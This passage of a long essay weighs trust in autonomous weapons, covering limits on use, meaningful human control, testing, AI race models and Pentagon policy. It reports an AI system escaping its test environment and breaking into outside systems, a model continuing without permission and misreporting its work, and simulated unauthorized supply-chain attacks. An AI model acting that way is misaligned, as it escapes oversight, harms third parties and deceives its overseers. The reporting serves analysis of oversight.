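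**Number of engagements.** A cap on strikes doesn't change the inequality for any single strike, since p, L and G stay the same, but it limits the harm if the army has misjudged p. A faulty program controlling a drone with one warhead can make only one wrongful attack before someone examines the result. Launching 50 such drones at a time instead of 1,000 keeps a shared flaw from causing more than 50 wrongful attacks at once.

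**Approval and the ability to stop.** Requiring approval returns the decision to a person, which helps only if that person has the information and time that the Patriot crews lacked. A stop button can prevent later strikes but often not the first. Both limits also need a communications link if the supervisor is remote, so the designer must decide what the weapon does when the link breaks. If it stops, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link, and if it carries on, the supervisor has lost control of an active weapon. DeBardeleben recommends keeping the means of stopping an AI agent outside the agent itself. In a drone, that could be a separate circuit that disarms the warhead even when the targeting program has crashed.

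### A gun at sea and a munition in a city

Defense One (2021) cited the Phalanx, a gun that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, as an example of the "extremely limited circumstances" in which autonomous weapons then existed. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose an army programs one to look for armed people in a city.

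| | Ship's close-in gun | Munition hunting people in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Intended target | Incoming missiles | Enemy fighters |
| How the weapon recognizes it | Mostly by speed and direction | By shape, clothing and movement |
| Possible mistakes | Aircraft flying toward the ship | Civilians, police, and fighters who are wounded or surrendering |
| Area | The sea and air close to the ship | Any street within range |
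| Supervision | A crew on board that can switch it off | A radio link, unless jamming has cut it |

For the gun, p is the chance that the object it fires at is a missile. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 40 sailors on average, and the worst likely mistake far out at sea is shooting down a small plane with two people aboard. If the navy counts every life equally, firing is worthwhile there when p exceeds 2/(2 + 40), or about 5%. Near an air route, where the gun might hit an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold rises to 200/(200 + 40), or about 83%. A captain who is unsure how well the gun tells aircraft from missiles can therefore use it far out at sea and switch it off near the air route.

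The munition's operator has no such option, because there are people on every street of an inhabited city. A short flight doesn't help much either, since a fighter can surrender or lose consciousness within seconds. The ICRC notes that to a sensor, a soldier laying down his rifle may look much like one about to raise it. A white flag is also ambiguous, because some governments take it as surrender and others as a request to talk. A smaller warhead and search area would reduce the number of people the munition could wrongly kill, but the munition would still have to identify who is a fighter and who has stopped fighting, and limits cannot replace the verified judgment that this requires.

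Many weapons fall between these two. The same munition could search for tanks along a front line that civilians left months ago, which is closer to the ship's gun. But armed forces are moving away from such restricted uses. The ICRC found in 2025 that most autonomous weapons still operated only where there were no civilians, or behind barriers that kept civilians out, but it warned that interest in offensive loitering munitions was eroding these restrictions. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a statement by the British advocacy group Article 36, quotes a report on munitions that needed no data link to their operator and had "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability."

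### Trusting the arrangement instead of the agent

DeBardeleben calls the general approach structural trust, and defines trust as "willingness to delegate under uncertainty when the risk has been assessed and bounded." In his field, scientific computing, an AI agent would get only the permissions its task requires. One process would propose a change, a reviewer with different information would examine it, and sensitive changes would wait for separate approval. The agent would first test changes where people could see and undo them, and it would refuse to act when its authorization was unclear. He argues that a modest model under these restrictions may be safer than a stronger one with direct access and poor records. A machine has no career to lose, and the restrictions are meant to make up for this accountability asymmetry.

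Most of this also applies to weapons, except that nobody can undo a killing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about software agents, says that irreversible tasks need stricter limits than reversible ones, and that tasks whose results are hard to check need either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. Whether an attack on a person was right can be hard to check even afterward, for example if it depends on what the dead man was about to do. An army can still use part of DeBardeleben's approach by letting a drone search, follow and report on its own while a person keeps the authority to fire.

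DeBardeleben admits that structural trust cannot repair a badly underestimated risk. This matters a great deal for weapons because the limits themselves depend on someone's estimate of L. If planners wrongly believe a coast is empty, the drone may stay within its boundaries and still kill people in a fishing camp there. An army that relies on limits can know less about the agent but must know more about the place. This is often a good exchange, since scouts can look for fishing camps but nobody can observe a drone's future decisions. In a war, though, what the scouts report may be out of date within hours.

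Research on organizations has treated limits and trust either as substitutes, so that a manager who trusts an employee less controls him more, or as complements that strengthen each other. McFarland suggests that the law should set limits on a system without dictating how it stays within them, and that designers should make sure operators need to trust it only inside those limits. For example, the law might fix a drone's area, hours and targets, and leave its route to the software.

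Coleman's inequality supports the idea that limits on use and verified judgment are substitutes, since a smaller potential loss (L) lowers the probability of trustworthiness (p) that an agent needs. Over time, they can also be complements. An agent with narrow authority builds up a record, as a lieutenant does with a platoon, and a good record can justify somewhat broader authority. But an army should widen the limits only to conditions similar to those in the record, because ten thousand correct engagements over open sea are almost no evidence of how an agent would perform in a city.

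### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners say that weapons must stay under "meaningful human control." Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) say the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" makes it easier for countries to talk to each other, but that the phrase still needs to be defined more fully. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, watches it, or approves each shot.

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and they set two conditions for meaningful human control.

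The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. It draws on Robert Nozick's idea that knowledge requires a belief that would have been different if the facts had been different. A targeting system tracks the presence of children if it would detect them when they were there and would not report them when they weren't. A good record does not show that a system meets this condition. One program distinguished huskies from wolves almost perfectly, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

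The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold him responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who could not control the car when it crashed but is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Tracing can fail even when everyone means well, because the person who understands the system may not be the one who accepts responsibility for it. The programmers may know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

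On this account, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control, and a commander who is far away when the weapon fires may have it. Control can also come from changing the surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under control in a lane closed to them, and a weapon could be under control in a closed military zone.

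Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that meaningful control doesn't guarantee good conduct. If a commander uses a weapon because he knows it cannot obey the laws of war, the attack is under human control, but he is guilty of a crime. Their definition of tracking also requires the system to follow human reasons without specifying whose.

"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. Limits on use don't remove that requirement, but they can reduce how much must be verified. Over open sea, whether a naval gun should fire depends on a few facts that its radar can measure, and a navy can test whether the gun responds to them. In a city, the decision depends on almost everything that distinguishes a fighter from a frightened man with a stick, and testing a system's response to all of that would mean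 fully verifying its judgment.

### Certifying the weapon beforehand

The roboticist Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks that the demand for human control puts people in charge when they perform worst. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she recalls that in 1994 American F-15 pilots mistook two American helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. In her view, a pilot who is short of time, afraid of being shot down and busy flying the plane can hardly exercise meaningful control.

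She proposes meaningful human certification instead, at two levels. First, senior officers decide that a target is legitimate and set the conditions under which the military may attack it. Second, the developer and the military prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies such targets and follows the rules of engagement better than people would in similar circumstances. She would also stop protecting American manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. She thinks the military would be obliged to use a weapon that passed these tests.

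Her argument is strongest for fixed targets such as bridges. Analysts can study a bridge for weeks, and a Tomahawk cruise missile can then hit it from over 1,000 miles away with an accuracy of about a meter, with no pilot who might be tired. But such a missile needs very little judgment, because people have already chosen its target. Certification can fail at that stage too. In 1999 an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but officials had used faulty maps and their review missed the error.

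Certification is much harder for targets that move or appear without warning. Cummings wrote that engineers did not know how to predict when vision software would misidentify something. The software has improved since 2019, but certifying a weapon for unforeseen situations still means verifying its judgment. A certificate also applies only to the conditions tested, so an army needs limits on area and targets to keep the weapon within them. Certification and limits therefore work best together, with testers establishing where a weapon is reliable and designers making it hard to use anywhere else.

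### Limits that cost too much

Commanders want autonomous weapons partly because the weapons can act without waiting for people, so commanders have reason to complain that limits take away this advantage. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this case with evidence from Ukraine. A single strike by a small piloted drone can require three to six people, and most drones become useless when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link to their operator. The paper warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," because Russia learns from every engagement while others deliberate.

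The objection is strong against limits that need a link to the operator, such as approval of each strike. It is weaker against limits that still work under jamming, such as a small warhead, a timer or a restriction to tanks. An army that gives up approval because of jamming can recover some of the lost safety by tightening these other limits. Nobody did this in Zaporizhzhia, where a drone with no link to an operator searched for targets beside an apartment building.

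CSIS's claim that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems also needs care, because CSIS says elsewhere in the paper that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish. CSIS also recommends that the United States gain experience first in training and exercises, in places it controls. That is itself a limit on area, and it gives up no military advantage because a training range has no enemy to defeat.

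A restriction that takes away nearly all of the gain may raise L/G even though it lowers L. In that case, the army would do better not to use the weapon. A defender who is losing a war may use it anyway, but should then admit to relying on necessity.

### Limits that fail

A limit helps only if it holds, and an enemy will try to break it. Many drones use satellite signals to find their position and the time, so an enemy who imitates those signals may defeat a drone's geographic boundary and its timer together. Suppose each fails in 1 flight out of 100. If the failures were independent, both would fail in only 1 flight out of 10,000, but if a false signal causes all of them, both fail in 1 out of 100. DeBardeleben raises the same problem for computer agents, whose separate safeguards may share one vulnerable interface. An army can reduce this risk by using limits with different physical causes.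 For example, a small battery ends a flight even if the satellite signals are false.

The system may also get past a limit without an enemy's help. DeBardeleben describes an AI system that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks in July 2026. It escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. The system was apparently still looking for solutions to the test.

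This happened on computer networks, and the testers had told the system to look for advanced ways of breaking in, so it doesn't show how often armed drones would escape their limits. It does show that whether a limit holds may depend on the agent's abilities, even if it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. A simple targeting program could not look for a gap in a boundary, but an agent that can plan and write code may find a way around any limit that consists only of software. It therefore needs limits it cannot tamper with, such as a mechanical lock on the warhead.

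People can undo limits too. DeBardeleben warns that an agent's authority may grow through many small steps that each look reasonable. A commander might extend a drone's area by a kilometer to catch a retreating column, then add an hour, then add trucks to the list of targets. If each change increases the expected number of dangerous encounters by 20%, ten changes increase it about sixfold. Someone therefore has to compare the current limits both with last week's and with the original ones, which the evidence supported.

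### Software that chooses but does not fire

The limits discussed so far apply to individual drones or weapons. CSIS argues that the important decisions are moving into software that commands many weapons at once. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drones, and its Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, microphones and civilians into one picture of the battlefield. CSIS expects such software to select targets and decide when to strike without an operator. It says people apply the US definition of an autonomous weapon only to the drone or missile, though the wording would also cover such software. CSIS wants the definition to include software that directs weapons.

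A drone might have a small warhead, ten minutes of battery life and permission to strike only one set of coordinates. If targeting software supplied the address of the wrong house, the drone would kill the family inside while staying within all of its limits, and an army that checked only the drone would not find the error.

CSIS is right about this gap, but it isn't clear how much its proposal would cover. Its definition requires software that can select and engage targets without further intervention, but elsewhere it says the rules should apply to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That would also include a program that only recommends targets to an officer. The ICRC treats such programs as decision support and leaves them out of its paper on autonomous weapons.

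The broader scope makes sense if approval has become a formality. An officer who gets 200 recommendations in a ten-hour shift has three minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, he can check only 30 and must accept the software's judgment on the other 170. An army could limit the software to 30 recommendations per officer per shift, require a second source for each, and forbid it from recommending homes as targets. These limits on number, evidence and type of target work even for software that never fires anything. But they would slow down a system whose main attraction is speed, so commanders will object to them for the same reason they object to approving each strike.

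### The objection from dignity

Some people think no limit on use could make it permissible for a machine to decide to kill a person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the Holy See among those who think such a decision is wrong however advanced the machine is.

In a 2016 speech quoted by SIPRI, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that letting machines determine when and where to use force against people would "reduce those humans to objects." Such a weapon compares sensor data with a stored profile and fires if they match. Nobody has considered the particular person it kills, or whether there was some way to avoid killing him.

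Another objection is the loss of mercy. A sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who is washing his shirt in a stream, but may decide not to. An autonomous weapon removes this discretion unless a supervisor has time to intervene. Programmers could add a rule for white flags, but mercy often goes beyond any rule. SIPRI notes that the weapon would still lack the human ability to adapt to the circumstances.

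A critic can reply that war has rarely given people this kind of recognition. Gunners who shell a trench do not consider each man in it, and a land mine can kill whoever sets it off. Defenders of the dignity view can answer that the gunners at least chose that trench at that moment and could have held their fire. They can also agree that anti-personnel mines are wrong, as most countries do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a different reply, since on their theory handing a decision to a machine does not in itself remove human responsibility for it. This addresses the worry that nobody would be to blame, but not Heyns's objection, because a commander can be fully responsible for a death without ever having thought about the person who died.

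Like the demand that whoever kills should act for moral reasons, this objection may lead to deaths that a more accurate machine would have prevented. Its effect depends heavily on how strictly people apply it. According to SIPRI, a strict version would require a human to reason about every use of force, which would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons except perhaps those that attack uninhabited military objects such as missiles. That exception would allow the ship's gun. Many people would prefer the ICRC's more moderate rule, which forbids weapons that target people directly but allows some that attack military objects. But tanks and warships have crews, and a machine that attacks one also kills people whom no one has considered.

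## How does the speed of AI development affect the grounds for trust?

An army can rely on test results for as long as the system and its surroundings stay much as they were during testing. That may be forty years for a rifle and a few months for a targeting program. People who want to hand over weapons sooner often appeal to speed, but they may mean either how fast fighting happens or how fast developers replace systems.

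The speed of combat limits what a person can do during an attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and a crew facing fifty missiles at once would have to let the computer fire or lose whatever it was defending. This is a reason to delegate the decision to fire, but not to shorten the testing beforehand, since a navy can spend five years testing a gun that decides in half a second. If anything, such a gun needs longer testing, because nobody will have time to correct its mistakes.

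The speed of development limits what anyone can learn about a weapon before it enters service. An army that tests for a year while its rival fields new software every few months will fight with older software. The same is true even if its weapons take an hour to choose a target, so fast development is no reason to leave people out of the decision to fire. An official who cites fast missiles to excuse a skipped test is confusing the speed of combat with the speed of development.

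### How test evidence expires

If a targeting program takes twelve months to test and its developer releases a new version every four months, version 4 will be out by the time testers report their results on version 1. Running many tests at once helps, but some tests can't be shortened, such as flying over real snow for a whole winter.

The old results are still some evidence about version 4, because it probably shares much of its design and training data with version 1. One way to allow for this is to count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. Suppose version 1 completed 30,000 trials without a wrongful engagement, which by the rule of three supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If the fraction is a tenth, those trials count as only 3,000 trials of version 4 and support a limit of 1 in 1,000. An army that had planned for at most 10 wrongful engagements in 100,000 must now plan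 for as many as 100, even though testers have seen no mistakes.

Testing every version does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the developer runs N clean trials on each version, and every replacement multiplies the value of all earlier trials by w. After many versions, the whole record is worth

N + wN + w²N + … = N/(1 − w).

With 10,000 trials per version and w at 0.1, the record never exceeds the equivalent of about 11,111 trials, however long the developer continues. With w at 0.9, it approaches 100,000. An army therefore has good reason to prefer small updates that change one part at a time.

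The figure of a tenth is an illustration, and nobody knows the value of w for any actual update. A uniform discount may also be misleading, because an update can break one thing and leave nearly everything else unchanged. Suppose 1 update in 20 raises the rate of wrongful engagements from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Before anyone tests the new version, the possibility of such a fault adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, to the expected rate, which is five times the old rate. Further trials on the old version cannot reduce this added risk. But 300 clean trials on the new version reduce the chance of a fault from 5% to about 0.3%, and the added risk to about 1 in 38,000. A short retest therefore catches most large faults, provided they appear under the test conditions.

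Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests of language models into one index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leader has held first place for about seven weeks. At that rate, if a tester spent a year evaluating the leading model, the lead would change about seven times before the evaluation was finished.

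An army can keep using a model for longer than seven weeks, even if it is no longer the best. The index also measures what models can do, not whether they show restraint. The finding matters most for a buyer who insists on having the leading model, because he will soon have to start testing again.

Even if the software stays the same, the evidence for trusting it eventually goes out of date because the enemy changes. A program that recognized nearly every enemy truck in the spring may miss half of them once the enemy covers them with a new kind of netting.

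### A successor that was worse at staying within limits

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within what its user had authorized. By the end of that month, the company had scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-6.1 sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, or misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them.

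These changes may be connected, since a model that pushes through obstacles may also push through those its user put there on purpose. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off. A commander faces a similar trade-off when he wants a drone to find another route if its first is blocked, but also to turn back at the edge of its permitted area.

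Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute make it harder to say whether even GPT-6 Astra was an improvement. In simulations, the institute counted how often OpenAI's models completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rates as 0% for GPT-5.5 (on a smaller set of tests), 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The institute tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected its behavior.

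OpenAI and the institute may both be right, because a completed attack takes skill as well as a willingness to try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol attempted an attack in 40% of its runs and succeeded in 16% of those attempts, while Astra attempted one in 32% and succeeded in 90%. Astra would be better behaved but would complete attacks in about 29% of its runs, compared with about 6% for Sol. A more capable successor can do more harm even if its judgment has improved slightly, so testers need to measure attempts and successes separately.

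OpenAI's decision is also evidence that retesting can work, since the company looked for a particular failure, found it and cancelled a launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. Earlier in the year, the company had also halted a large training run, which it restarted on August 28 after adding new safety and security requirements. These delays were short, but a buyer who depends on a company's tests also depends on its willingness to lose sales when the results are bad.

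### The Pentagon's case for moving fast

In a memo of January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He orders officials to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models in future.

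Thirty days is not long to gather evidence. A tester who ran one trial an hour, day and night, would complete 720 trials. If none failed, they would support a failure rate below about 1 in 240. With 42 test stations running in parallel, the tester could complete 30,000 trials, but would have no time left to correct a fault and start again.

The deadline concerns AI models in general, many of which will never be used with weapons. One project gives chatbots to the department's three million staff. Another develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

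Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes testing and certification. He could mean obstacles to testing or the tests themselves, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding," which suggests the tests. A new board will meet monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. Brianna Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, points out that the directive requiring rigorous tests of autonomous weapons is internal policy, not statute, so the board might be able to waive it. She adds that the usual process for revising such directives is too slow to keep up with the technology.

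The memo's main claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means how well a system's conduct matches what people intend. The claim is plausible for a program that summarizes reports, since someone can check the summary and an error does little harm. For a weapon, the claim means that the loss from refusing to use the weapon (N) exceeds the expected harm from its mistakes. That may be true of one weapon in one war, but Hegseth applies it to every system the department might buy.

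He has a better argument about evidence. He wants operators to try new systems in the field and report problems within days, so that developers can update the systems faster than an enemy can adapt. Operators see smoke and snow that a simulator may leave out, and a fault does less harm if developers correct it quickly. A flaw that causes two wrongful engagements a month causes 24 if the fix takes a year, but two if it takes a month.

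This works well for planning software, whose mistakes an officer can often catch before anyone gets hurt. With an autonomous weapon, the feedback includes the people it has wrongly killed, and each quick update makes some of the evidence about the previous version obsolete. The measures listed in the memo include speed of deployment, usage and effect on the mission, but not the rate of wrongful engagements. According to Air University's account of a speech by Hegseth, he said measures of deployment speed would become "the new benchmarks for programs across the department." Managers judged on speed have little reason to ask for another month of tests.

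The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. It cites the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI as reasons the US military may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems."

An untested autonomous weapon is justified only if both reasons apply and there is evidence that waiting would do more harm than the weapon's likely mistakes.

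Elsewhere, the doctrine is more cautious. It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Some targeting experts hope AI will catch human errors, for instance by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. Used this way, faster software would give people more time to think.

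Some supporters of faster adoption do not want to cut back on testing. Flournoy (2023), a former senior Pentagon official, argued that the United States must adopt "responsible AI" faster or risk losing the military superiority that protects it and its allies. If "responsible" includes adequate testing, she and those who want to wait may disagree only about how much testing is adequate. They could then agree to hire more testers and build more test ranges, which would speed up adoption without weakening the evidence for trusting the systems.

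The pressure for speed has continued. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the military's scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to reach its first operational capability by October 1, 2027. A deadline can be useful for creating a headquarters, but setting one for arming a particular system commits an army before it knows the test results.

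### What an army gains and loses by waiting

The basic case for waiting is that an army can arm a better system later but cannot undo a killing. How much it gains depends on how quickly the system improves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an army would use a weapon 1,000 times a month, and that its rate of wrongful engagements will halve from 1% to 0.5% over the next six months. If the army starts now, it will make 10 wrongful engagements a month at first and 5 a month by the end. If the rate falls by the same proportion each month, the total over the six months is

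∫₀⁶ 10 × 2^(−t/6) dt = 10 × (6/ln 2) × (1 − ½) ≈ 43.

An army that waits six months avoids these 43 wrongful engagements and ends up with the same weapon it would have had anyway, but it gives up about 5,957 correct engagements. If a wrongful engagement does harm L and a correct one brings gain G, waiting is better when 43L > 5,957G, that is, when L is more than about 138 times G.

The army can also start partway through the six months. If L is 138 times G, the weapon is worth using under Coleman's inequality once its failure rate drops below about 0.72%, which happens just before the end of the third month. Starting then is better than either starting today or waiting the full six months, by about the value of 500 correct engagements.

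A better version may always be on its way, but at some point waiting for it stops being worthwhile, even for a very cautious army. If the rate of wrongful engagements keeps halving every six months, a second half-year of waiting avoids only about 22 of them and a third about 11, while in each half-year the army goes without the weapon for roughly 6,000 engagements.

The figure of 43 is also correct only if nobody attacks the same targets in the meantime. If soldiers with older weapons carry out the 6,000 engagements and make mistakes in 2% of them, they will attack the wrong people 120 times. Waiting then adds about 77 wrongful engagements instead of avoiding 43. But an army that is not fighting gives up no engagements by waiting, so it loses the least by testing in peacetime. Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" leaves out this advantage for any weapon that no current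 war requires.

The weapon might also not improve in storage if its developers need data from the battlefield. It may still have a 1% failure rate after six months, and the army will have postponed the mistakes without avoiding them. CSIS's point that Russia learns from every engagement gives this concern some support. But developers can collect much of the data they need from unarmed flights, or from flights on which a person approves each strike.

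The next version may be worse, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, so the army has to test whether it has improved. At the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 4,700 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. If the army waits six months and then fields the newest version without testing, it gives up nearly 6,000 engagements based only on a forecast that the newer version will be better.

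### Why rivals may cut safety

Even an army that would prefer to wait may go ahead because it expects its rival to do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this problem among teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Armies buying drones face similar incentives.

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is "enmity," or how much a team minds losing to another. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

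The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ. But the lower safety also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which costs it ε/n. It keeps cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, at

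s = µ/(en),

or chooses full safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more. The model's formulas for the three information cases give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
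| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the first row, with no information, both teams choose s = 0.5. Each has an even chance of winning and then an even chance of success, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would expect 0.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, describes the result as a race to the bottom on safety. Each team has a reason to cut its precautions, although all would do better if none did.

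Information about rivals' capabilities makes matters worse because a team that knows it has a close rival could lose its lead by taking many precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions.

### Which assumptions drive the result

The result depends heavily on the assumption that cutting safety greatly improves a team's chance of winning. When skill matters much more than precautions, teams have little reason to cut them. An army can reduce the advantage of skipping tests by making them faster, since a test that takes a week gives a rival less time to get ahead than one that takes a year.

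The other is that losing is very bad. With e at 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. This makes some sense if the first powerful AI decides everything afterward, but a race for better targeting software has no such end point. An army that fields a new version two months after its rival is at a disadvantage for those two months and may lose a battle, but it need not lose the war. The rapid changes of lead that Epoch AI found also suggest that second place is often temporary.

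Officials' beliefs about the harm of losing an AI race may matter more than the actual harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. An army can therefore act as if coming second would be extremely harmful even when the real harm would be small.

Armies could cut safety further than the model predicts. In the model, a disaster wipes out the payoff of the team that caused it, so every team has a selfish reason to take some care. But an army that skips testing an autonomous weapon may lose very little when the weapon kills villagers, unless someone makes the army bear more of the consequences.

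In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, and nobody catches careless teams. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) instead models many rounds. In each round, teams share a benefit in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team gets nothing if it is exposed. Suppose cutting corners doubles a team's speed, so that its share against a safe rival rises from half to two-thirds. If the chance of exposure is p, its expected share is (1 − p) × 2/3, which is less than half when p is more than a quarter. Even fairly unreliable inspectors could therefore make cutting corners less profitable than working safely in that round.

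The size of the danger also affects whether teams develop AI safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyzes a game in which two teams must each be either always safe or always unsafe. If an unsafe team has less than about a 51.5% chance of losing everything, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe. Above about 92.1%, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe. In between, either outcome is stable because each team does best by matching the other. In the experiment, falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development.

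Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. They wrote after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to pace AI development so that safety research could catch up. In their model, safety advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that either firm can go. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by

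(1 − g)(α − β).

Both firms are worse off racing once the effective risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits exceeds this rate. For example, if racing together raises profits by 4% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the limit is a 2% risk per year. At intermediate risks above that limit, the firms may still race, because each has reason to if it expects the other to. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back without a government forcing them to.

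In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams cannot respond to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to take risks. Which result applies to armies depends on whether they can see and respond to each other's moves in time.

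This kind of restraint requires a shared interest in avoiding disaster, which rival armies have to some extent. Neither side wants a faulty system to start a nuclear war, so each has a selfish reason to hold back if it can see that the other is doing so. They have much less reason to hold back when a system's mistakes would kill only foreign civilians. They also hide their best weapons, so a rival's promise to wait for better tests would be hard to check.

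## Who decides whether a system may be armed?

Two people can agree that a targeting program makes at most one wrongful attack in 10,000 and still disagree about whether to arm it. Tests can establish an upper limit on the error rate, but somebody has to decide whether that limit is low enough and how far to trust it in snow, under jamming or against an inventive enemy. The armed forces that would use the weapon, the company that makes its software, the legislature that pays for it and the community of states all claim a say. They differ in what they know about the system, what they stand to gain from it, and whom they answer to if it kills the wrong people.

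### The Pentagon's own rules

The US military mainly uses Directive 3000.09 to decide whether a system may be armed. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It does not ban any weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the policy, told reporters that it only lays out requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems (Breaking Defense, 2023).

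The US Department of Defense wants testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that failures will be rare and limited. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

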